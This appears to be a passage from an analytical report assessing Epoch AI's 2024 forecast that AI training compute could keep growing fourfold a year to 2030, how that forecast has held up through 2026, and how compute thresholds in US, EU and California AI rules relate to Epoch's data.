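The August report's conclusion may still be right, because the threshold depends heavily on other assumptions. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, it rises with the square of the training time, so training for nine months instead of three raises it ninefold, to almost 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It also rises with the square of the batch size. Their formula assumes batches of about 4 million tokens, while the August report used 60 million, a number based on speculation about GPT-4. If developers could use much larger batches without wasting compute, the threshold would be far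 above the trend. In the most favourable case Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated, it was 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

Better hardware would also raise the threshold, to 4 × 10^29 if every chip could communicate as fast as chips in the same server. So 40% utilisation is plausible for 2030, but only if developers train for most of a year, use larger batches or get much better networks.

### How much one training run can use

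The assumption that one training run could use 26% of the available chips or power has a weaker basis. The researchers estimated that Google, the largest owner of AI chips, had about a third of the world's stock at the start of 2024, and they assumed that a company would use 80% of its chips for training. They argued that laboratories should spend about equally on training models and running them. If compute then grows fourfold in a year, serving the existing models takes only a quarter of the new total and leaves the rest for training the next ones.

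By this argument, the share for training should be 75%, not 80%, but the difference is minor. The bigger problem is that the argument leaves little capacity for experiments or rapid growth in the number of users. It also assumes that the largest owner of chips will put nearly all of its training capacity into a single model.

In 2025, individual training runs used a much smaller share of the world's AI compute than the 2024 report assumed. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, individual frontier runs were using about 2.5% of installed capacity. If that share stayed the same, the chip limit of 9 × 10^29 FLOP would fall to about 9 × 10^28, below the trend. Epoch AI has also estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. A single run using the share that the 2024 report assumed would have taken about as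 much compute as all three companies used in total.

However, 2.5% is what developers chose to use, while 26% was an estimate of what one developer could use. Epoch's 2025 report treats the difference as room for training runs to grow faster than the world's stock of chips. The report projects that installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year and runs get 20% longer each year, the largest run would use about 16% of capacity after five years. If compute grows fivefold a year and runs get only 10% longer, the largest run would use about 75%, which no company could get while it had serious competitors. Of these two rates, only fourfold growth to 2030 is compatible with the original assumption.

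### Hundreds of billions of dollars

The main condition in the 2024 report is that a developer can pay for the hardware. To train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP in three months, it would need about 30 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed chips would get 44% faster and 10% more expensive each year. By 2030 that would mean about 3.4 million chips at roughly $53,000 each, or $180 billion, which the researchers rounded to $200 billion. Training for six months instead would halve the cost. The $200 billion is the purchase price of the hardware, and the amortised cost of the run would be much lower.

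The researchers thought it at least plausible that companies would spend this much. They pointed to reports that Stargate might cost $100 billion, and to the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. If AI could do much of that work, investing trillions of dollars to build it would make economic sense.

In an appendix, the researchers calculated that, with a 2% discount rate, a society might give up 26% of its consumption every year to reach full automation in 20 years instead of 30. In the United States, that would be about $4.7 trillion a year. The calculation assumes that consumption becomes infinite once automation arrives, and the researchers called their assumptions aggressive. It also counts the benefit to everyone, whereas a company can raise money only against what it expects to earn, and competition could pass most of the gains on to customers.

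Epoch kept the same condition in 2025, when it predicted that compute could stay on trend until 2030 as long as investment kept growing. That condition makes investors important readers of the 2024 report. Investors who expected a shortage of power or data to stop scaling within a year or two had good reason not to finance it, and the report gave them grounds to reconsider.

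## 2024 to 2026: how the report was received and how its forecast has held up

The August 2024 report was about what AI companies could do by 2030 if they were willing to pay for it. *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, kept that condition. It said the projected training runs "could be technically feasible" and introduced the consequences with an "if". It got one detail wrong, saying that a training run at a single site would need 1 to 5 GW, when Epoch's researchers had meant that a site could supply that much.

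AXRP's *37* (October 2024), a podcast interview with Sevilla, also treated continued growth as an open question. The host asked when companies would run out of computers and whether scaling could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Forecasters also used Epoch's numbers. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, compares the chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4 with those due at its site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Their total speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, close to Epoch's fourfold. But the author expects growth to slow after 2028, before the end of the report's forecast period. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asked forecasters in September 2025 whether anyone would complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP by June 2027. It gave Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 as the starting point.

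Energy specialists were more interested in total electricity demand than in the largest training run. An engineer argued in *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, a 2026 forum post, that most forecasts, including Epoch's, start from the supply of chips and data centres. The engineer started instead from how much people might want to use AI, which could require far more power, but admitted being new to computing infrastructure.

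Epoch AI itself provides the clearest case of the forecast being repeated without the condition that investors keep paying. In November 2026 it wrote on its trends dashboard that the growth in compute, power and cost appeared "set to continue through 2030".

### From "feasible" to "likely"

Epoch had made the stronger claim in September 2025, in *AI in 2030*. Epoch AI wrote there that exponential growth would "likely continue to 2030", although the next sentence promised only to show that this was feasible. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, and a company that builds large models benefits when people expect scaling to continue. Epoch's researchers did, however, give reasons for moving from "feasible" to "likely":

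- Someone extrapolating the compute trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well.
- Companies were already planning and paying for the next generation of computing clusters, which would keep growth on trend until about 2028.
- The revenues of leading AI developers were growing two- to threefold a year. If that continued, they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to justify clusters costing about $200 billion.

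The case is strongest up to 2028. After that it depends on revenue growth continuing for several more years.

They projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use 10^29 FLOP, half the 2024 figure, and 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models of 2025. These projections don't quite match, since 1,000 times Grok 4's training compute would be 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

*AI in 2030* also forecasts what models will be able to do by extending trends in benchmark scores. The researchers predicted that AI would solve SWE-bench, a set of well-defined software problems, in 2026 and possibly the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in 2027. They declined to predict when AI would match skilled people at every cognitive task, because existing benchmarks might leave out the hardest parts of human work.

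### Shrinking returns

Soon after the 2024 report came out, journalists wrote that AI companies were getting disappointing results from larger pre-training runs. The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. The feasibility of bigger runs would matter little if they no longer produced much better models.

Epoch AI replied by separating several meanings of "hitting a wall". Its researchers found little public evidence that the mathematical relationship between compute and prediction error no longer held, and they thought benchmark scores were roughly on trend. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and 26% higher on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A tenfold increase in compute had recently brought gains of 14% and 19% on the same tests. The researchers accepted, however, that scaling was getting harder because of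 the money, power, chips and data it required.

The benchmark comparison is good evidence that returns did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that compute produced the gains. GPT-4.5 may also have had better methods and data, and training compute explained less than half of the variation in GPQA scores across models.

OpenAI also had to consider whether a bigger pre-training run was the best use of its chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You said he believed OpenAI's staff thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Reasoning training was giving similar improvements for much less money. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, thought pre-training would become attractive again once those easy gains ran out.

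You also pointed to a shortage of chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips for three months, leaving too few for users and experiments. He called that "pretty irresponsible" and did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. Transformer disclosed that the article's author had copy-edited the Epoch piece that was one of its key sources, so the article is not independent support for Epoch's view.

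### Would investors stop paying?

An argument for an earlier slowdown also came from within Epoch, in Second and Ho's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published on 5 September 2025. They reasoned that because nobody knows how much money a much larger model would earn, a cautious investor would pay for perhaps ten times as much compute, see what the resulting products earned, and decide whether to pay for the next increase.

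Each step also takes longer than the one before. According to Second and Ho, a company could rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth took about half a year. Data centres and power plants costing $10 billion to $30 billion took two to three years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which took four to five years. Their best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute added about a year to the lead time. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 on the existing trend, but not until about 2035 with longer lead times.

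The size of this effect is uncertain. Near the end of the article, Second and Ho considered that each tenfold increase might add "4 months instead of 8 months", which doesn't match their earlier figure of a year. They also acknowledged that companies might speed up construction or find ways to judge returns before releasing a product.

Their forecast differs from the one in *AI in 2030* partly because it concerns a company's total stock of compute. A laboratory can keep increasing its largest training run by giving it a bigger share of that stock. Second and Ho thought this could maintain fivefold growth for another year or two, so the largest runs of 2026 are a poor test of their prediction.

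Investment is a better test, and so far it has not slowed. Second and Ho had estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, slower than the threefold growth in its compute spending that Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Rising revenue helped pay for this spending. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimated that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's had risen from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. This growth gave some evidence of returns to investors who had been waiting for it. However, no company had yet reached the scale at which Second and Ho expected the longest delays.

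### Grids and permits

The 2024 report relied on utilities' forecasts of how quickly they could add capacity, and critics of such plans had good reason to expect delays. Second and Ho noted that US federal environmental reviews took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though they expected reviews to matter less in the political climate of 2025.

Developers have responded by planning their own power supplies. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 data centre projects of over 100 megawatts announced since 2021. The developers of the largest, multi-gigawatt AI campuses intend to build and run power plants that are not connected to the grid. They would avoid the wait for a grid connection but would still need turbines, fuel and permits. An announced plant may never produce electricity.

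Construction has gone fairly quickly at the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Second and Ho had expected Meta's Hyperion site to take until late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch's newest projection is 2028. Meta still has to meet that date, and a few well-financed sites are weak evidence of how the rest of the industry will cope with grid constraints.

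### The compute crunch

By 2026 Epoch's researchers were also worried about whether there would be enough chips to run trained models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, ran the open model Kimi K2.6.

Emberson and Sevilla's calculation divides each request into two stages. The model first processes the whole prompt, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chips can calculate. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the chips can move data from memory. Emberson and Sevilla corrected the theoretical speeds using 111 real tests, which lowered the estimated output of a 72-chip rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

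The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, as in long programming tasks. The researchers estimated that demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The chips therefore had plenty of capacity for short prompts but possibly not enough for long ones.

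Demand also appeared to be growing much faster than supply, at around tenfold a year compared with 3.4-fold. The demand figure is the less reliable of the two because it counts all tokens equally, whether they come from a small, cheap model or a large one. In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reported faster growth in the capacity to run AI agents, but even that rate is less than half the estimated growth in demand.

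Signs of a compute shortage had appeared by then. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. When customers are waiting for capacity, a laboratory gives up more revenue by reserving chips for a long training run.

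### Forecast and outcome in late 2026

The 2024 projection started from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the trend of fourfold annual growth had continued from the report's publication date, the largest training run would have reached about 10^27 FLOP by mid-October 2026.

| | 2024 report | Newest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, autumn 2026 | About 10^27 FLOP, on trend | Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 FLOP; GPT-6 Astra: nearly 10^27 FLOP |
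| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | About 1.2 GW in November 2026; about 2.7 GW planned for 2028 |

Grok 4 was still the largest run known to Epoch AI in September 2026. It was ahead of the trend when it came out in 2025, but would be at half the trend level by October 2026. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) relays a higher figure from The New York Times, nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that figure is right, the forecast was very accurate.

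Some forum writers think Anthropic passed 10^27 FLOP earlier in the year with its Mythos model. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that Anthropic used 300 MW of chips, which could do about 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Running them for three months at 40% utilisation would give 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That figure is an estimate of what Anthropic could have done with an assumed share of its chips, and the company has not confirmed it.

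Anthropic's disclosures suggest that most of its models used much smaller training runs. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a company statement that most Claude models released in 2026 had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Mythos could still be an exception. The disclosure doesn't contradict Epoch's forecast, which was about the largest runs, but it makes the size of those runs a poorer guide to what AI can do, because some of these Claude models advanced the frontier of capabilities with a tenth or less of the compute that the trend implied.

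The forecast for power at a single site has held up well. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 MW. That figure covers only the computing equipment. Adding about 20% for cooling and other losses, as the 2024 report did, gives roughly 1.2 GW. The site therefore reached the low end of the range forecast for 2030 about three years early, although Epoch's estimates for individual sites can easily be off by a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. No site in the ranking is due to come close to 5 GW.

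### Which limit has bound so far

Latency has not yet limited the size of training runs. The report's lowest estimate of the latency limit was 3 × 10^30 FLOP, about 3,000 times the largest training run plausibly reported so far.

Training data may soon become a constraint. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that developers could exhaust public text before 2027, but did not think this would stop scaling. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* concludes that the largest models of 2026 have enough data, but that a model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would need 4.5 times as much data as developers could supply.

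Power at a single site has been less restrictive than the report suggested it might be. In early 2026 the largest data centre had the capacity of nearly 500,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The record has since tripled to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. But several customers may share a site, so one developer can't necessarily use all of it.

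You's account of OpenAI in 2025 suggests that chips have come closest to limiting the largest runs. The shortage was of installed, usable chips, so slow construction and a lack of power probably contributed, but the available evidence can't separate these causes from limits on manufacturing. Short training runs make the shortage worse. The 2024 report assumed that runs would keep getting longer, but a year later Epoch AI found reports that they had settled at around two months.

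Even a large laboratory uses a modest share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users combined. A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the industry's if the laboratory takes a larger share, but not indefinitely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about a quarter of the total in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by about 2028.

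## 2023 to 2026: compute thresholds and government reports

The United States, the European Union and California each adopted a compute threshold for regulating AI. A developer whose training run uses more compute than the threshold may have to notify officials, test the model for dangerous abilities or publish a safety plan. The official texts and the drafters' explanations give little support for the common assumption that the thresholds rest on data from Epoch, which keeps the best-known public record of training compute. Governments have since used Epoch's data a good deal, however.

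### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The Federal Register (2023) published President Biden's executive order on AI on 1 November. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the order contained the first working example of a compute threshold. It required developers to report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

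California's legislators used the same threshold. State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024, but Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 with the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

The European Union set a threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act, which the Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

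All these numbers are the total operations used to train a model. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press article published by KSL, wrongly gives the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed at which Grok 4's training run would take five seconds.

The EU's official reasoning is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text. It treats training compute as one of several approximations for a model's capabilities and calls for an "initial threshold" that officials should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. It includes no calculation or data source. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* traces the stricter tier of rules to the European Parliament's position of June 2023, which negotiators reconciled with the Council's that December. This history explains why the Act has a stricter tier, but not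 why the tier starts at 10^25.

The best clue to how the EU chose 10^25 FLOP is that it lies just below the training compute of GPT-4, which Epoch's staff put at 2 × 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, says the EU's number was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced of the time. Epoch's director, Sevilla, was one of the study's four authors. If he had known that the drafters used Epoch's data, the study would have been an obvious place to mention it, but it only infers the number's purpose. The drafters could also have got a figure for GPT-4 elsewhere. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP from a different source published in 2023, and Epoch's own estimate relied on public second-hand reports.

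The American number depended even less on precise data. Wiener defended 10^26 as a way to exclude existing models, which developers had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities. He needed only a rough idea of how much compute those models had used, because 10^26 was five times Epoch's figure for GPT-4. GPT-4 would have stayed below the threshold even if it had used twice as much compute as Epoch estimated. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, said the FLOP count was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the number arbitrary, and Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research division, found no clear scientific support for using such measures as a proxy for risk.

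Epoch's records may well have shaped the drafters' general sense of how large models were. But nobody has produced a document showing that they chose either threshold because of Epoch, and they could have chosen the same round numbers without its data.

After the EU set its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission cited Epoch's 2024 cost research in its questions and answers about the Act, saying that training a model with that much compute costs tens of millions of euros. This fits Epoch's amortised cost of $40 million for GPT-4, which used about twice as much compute. Such figures go out of date quickly. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the same training run will cost just over a third as much after three years, so smaller companies will gradually be able to afford to train models that reach the threshold.

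### Projecting the number of models

A threshold set just above or below the largest model of its day won't stay there for long. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models would pass various lines by 2030. The researchers thanked an official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for support and input throughout the project, so at least one government took a close interest in the question. They made the projection in four steps:

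1. They estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from the money invested in hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys and the length of the run.
2. They projected how many notable models developers would release each year.
3. They spread those models over different levels of compute, using the pattern from 2010 to 2024 and adjusting it for how many models they expected to come within a factor of ten of the largest.
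4. They drew random samples from this distribution and counted the models above each line.

The first step is easy to reproduce for 2030 with the middle values of the published ranges:

- An H100 with its share of the server and network cost about $36,000 and ran at about 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. That is 1.4 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar in mid-2023.
- At 1.3-fold growth a year, a dollar buys about 7.6 × 10^10 at the start of 2030.
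- A cluster costing $200 billion would do 1.5 × 10^22 operations a second.
- Training for 184 days gives about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP.

This is close to the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch's researchers had called feasible in August 2024.

The researchers varied three of the inputs to make a conservative and an aggressive scenario. The last row gives the resulting number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

| Value for 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
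|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Companies finish the clusters they are already building, spending levels off, and only one or two developers stay at the frontier. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue and many companies compete. The researchers estimated that this would require 700 gigawatts of electricity for training alone in 2030, compared with about 11 gigawatts for all the world's AI data centres in 2024. They called it plausible but unlikely. The range from 61 to 528 is therefore better read as two extremes than as a forecast in which every value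 is equally likely.

The median scenario departs somewhat from the simple extrapolation that the researchers describe. They start from $3 billion for the largest cluster at the beginning of 2025 and say that investment has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the largest cluster would cost more than $200 billion before the end of 2028 and more than $700 billion at the start of 2030. But they reduced their figure for 2030 from $300 billion because the total power demand looked too high. The reduction has little effect on the number of models above 10^26, which by 2030 depends much more on how many models developers release and how compute is distributed among them.

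Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for a regulator. In 2025 Epoch's staff knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP will be less than a thousandth of the largest training run by 2030, much as 10^23 was in 2025. If Epoch's data covered the same share of models then, the 235 models projected to be above 10^26 FLOP would imply about 900 worldwide.

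The researchers also tested the method on past data. Using data up to 2022, they predicted how many new models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024, and were wrong by five models on average. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. These results are encouraging, but an error of five is large for a threshold that only ten models pass. The researchers also extrapolated training compute directly, so the test didn't cover the investment forecasts.

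### A worked count

Kumar and Manning (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, made a separate forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and divided it among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models ten times as large received, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute. Because each of those models also needed ten times as much, the group contained about the same number of models as the one below it.

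Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will release 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Suppose, then, that every tenfold band of compute contains 15 new models a year. Suppose also that the largest run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, as with Grok 4, and grows fourfold a year. The number of bands between the threshold and the largest run is the logarithm, to base ten, of the largest run divided by 10^26:

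new models above the line = 15 × log10(largest run / 10^26)

For 2025 this gives 15 × log10(5) = 15 × 0.70, or about 10 models. The table continues the calculation and compares each result with Epoch's median projection for the end of that year.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Bands above 10^26 | New models | Total so far | Epoch's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
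| 2026 | 2 × 10^27 | 1.3 | 20 | 30 | About 30 |
| 2027 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.9 | 29 | 59 | 80 |
| 2028 | 3 × 10^28 | 2.5 | 38 | 97 | |
| 2029 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 3.1 | 47 | 144 | 235 |

Every year the largest training run moves another 0.6 bands above the fixed threshold, so nine more new models exceed it than the year before. The total rises faster still because earlier models remain above the threshold. Epoch's numbers exceed the ones calculated here after 2026, partly because its researchers expected the number of notable models to grow by 18% a year, while this calculation keeps 15 in every band.

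If the regulator instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, it would cover about 15 new models every year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that governments would have to hire people able to interpret test results for every model above the threshold.

The count for 2026 may be lower than either projection. The largest training run reported so far used about 10^27 FLOP, and with that figure the formula gives 15 new models instead of 20. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models did not exceed the threshold.

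### Whether to raise the European threshold

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They thought the rules should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that a threshold of 10^25 would mostly add older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They acknowledged that, because of algorithmic progress, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability would have to fall over time. They still favoured raising it because regulators can examine only a limited number of models, and because society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous.

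This rule makes sense if the models trained with the most compute are also the most capable. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models cast doubt on that, because they advanced the frontier but would fall below the proposed threshold. The Act lets the Commission designate a model individually, whatever its training compute, so a higher threshold would move important models from an automatic rule to case-by-case decisions. An earlier paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), gives the better argument for keeping a threshold: compute should be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and it is less serious for such a filter to include some harmless models than to miss dangerous ones.

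Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that automatically follows the largest training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. This would keep the number of models above the threshold manageable, but officials would need to know how large the largest run was. In late 2026 they could have used Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, giving a threshold of 5 × 10^25, or the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, giving about 10^26. Which companies the law covered would then depend on an outsider's estimate. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could also influence the threshold through what they chose to disclose.

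The study's own projection shows how hard the workload is to forecast. Using Epoch's data, Erben and colleagues estimated how many models would be above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals run from 25 models to 2,007. The low end is below the roughly 30 public models that Kumar and Manning reported for April 2025, also from Epoch's data. Kumar and Manning expected 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. They warned that the number covered by the law could be lower, since some models never reach the European market, or higher, since a company that modifies someone else's model may take on the same duties.

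The definition of a model complicates this further. Epoch's projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Guidelines for the AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Act's definition of training compute also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so a developer's legal total can be higher than the figure in Epoch's database.

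By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The study by Erben and colleagues is the most direct link between Epoch's data and a decision about a threshold, but the decision it recommended had not been made.

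### Stanford's AI Index

Many officials and journalists see Epoch's data in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Epoch supplies it with data, and the two organisations have worked together on the cost of training models. In the first chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, most charts about notable models use Epoch's database, and the captions credit it.

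Epoch's estimates can lose their uncertainty ranges when other reports cite them. In May 2024, Epoch estimated that the training compute of notable models was growing 4.1 times a year, which is a doubling time of 5.9 months, with a 90% interval from 5.5 to 6.4. The main text of the 2025 AI Index cites Epoch for a doubling time of roughly five months, which is outside that interval, and gives no interval of its own. The AI Index team may have used a newer estimate, or one for the largest language models, which were growing about fivefold a year. Over four years, the totals implied by the two rates differ by a factor of almost three.

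The same figure appears in the chapter's highlights as a finding of "new research", without Epoch's name. Busy readers are more likely to see the highlights than page 33. An official who copied the figure from the highlights would naturally cite Stanford, and someone who then found it on Epoch's website might think two organisations had measured it separately.

The AI Index team handled other estimates more carefully. The table also includes the European Commission's cost figure and an estimate of algorithmic progress from the International AI Safety Report 2026, which international experts wrote for governments.

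| Document | Epoch's estimate | Uncertainty given |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Training compute doubles about every five months | None |
| AI Index | Developers will use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032 | Full 80% interval |
| AI Index | The indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens | Median only; Epoch's range was 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| AI Index | The price of a given level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year | Full range across tasks |
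| European Commission | A run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros | Order of magnitude only |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year | Interval from the 2024 study |

People who cite Epoch's estimates seem to include the uncertainty when the range is part of the point. Any single date for when training data will run out provokes argument, and a price decline of "9- to 900-fold" is striking because the range is so wide. They can easily drop the interval from a simple growth rate. The Commission's vague wording is a reasonable compromise because it implies no more precision than Epoch's research can support.

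An AI Index footnote defines a petaFLOP as a quadrillion operations per second, but the chart it accompanies shows total operations for whole training runs. The Associated Press article contains the same mistake.

### When the database shapes the finding

Mistaking a feature of the database for a change in the world is a bigger problem than omitting an interval. The AI Index team reported that the United States, China, the EU and Britain all released fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023, and one of its charts shows the total falling from 105 to 61. The team found the cause hard to pinpoint but suggested that training runs had become larger and new approaches harder to develop.

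Two months later, Epoch's researchers attributed a similar decline in their data to delays in identifying and documenting models. Some models qualify as notable only after other researchers have cited them many times, which can take years, and details of a model may come out long after its release. A copy of the database from a year earlier also showed a decline, but it began in an earlier year. A real decline would have begun in the same year in both copies. Epoch AI allowed that part of the decline might be real, but delay is clearly the better explanation for most of it.

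The same delay affects a more widely quoted finding, that industry produced about 90% of notable models in 2024. Epoch counted none from universities working alone. Expensive models qualify as notable as soon as they are released, and companies build nearly all of them, while academic papers qualify later, once they have been cited enough. A footnote in the AI Index warns that the zero doesn't mean universities produced nothing important, but the chapter's highlights give the 90% figure without that warning. Industry's lead is surely real, given the cost of training, but the database exaggerates it for the most recent year.

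Comparisons between countries have a related weakness. The AI Index credits the United States with 40 notable models in 2024 and China with 15, but acknowledges that Epoch's staff may overlook models from countries that get less coverage. It also repeats Epoch's finding that training compute for the largest Chinese language models had grown threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold a year elsewhere since 2018. Growth rates for language models depend heavily on the starting date, so part of the gap could come from the different periods.

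### Several reports, one source

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025, cited Epoch, as did a Federal Reserve note of 6 October 2025 on AI competition among advanced economies. If these two publications and the AI Index all took a number from Epoch, their agreement is not independent confirmation, because an error in Epoch's database would appear in all three.

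Kumar and Manning expected a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch's researchers expected 80 by the start of that year. The forecasts are about a year apart, which is close for such an uncertain quantity. But Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to 296 models from Epoch's database and took one of their growth rates from it too. The agreement is evidence that Epoch's conclusion doesn't depend much on its choice of method, not that the database is right. Shared data doesn't guarantee agreement either, since the European study used the same data and produced a huge range.

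Even critics of compute thresholds use Epoch's data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* takes its estimate for Google's Gemini 1.5 from Robi Rahman and colleagues, who compiled it at Epoch. Markus Anderljung, the director of policy and research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Epoch that it was among the organisations he cited most often. This reliance is reasonable, mainly because few others do the work. But governments would now benefit more from a second team that estimated compute for the same leading models without looking at Epoch's notes than from another report that cites them.

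### Advice to governments

Governments also consult Epoch directly. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists consultations for the UK's science department in 2024 and 2025 and technical consultations for the EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, in 2026. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for a short analysis of generations of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* describes a retainer under which staff reply to questions within 24 hours. Its current and former clients include the EU AI Office.

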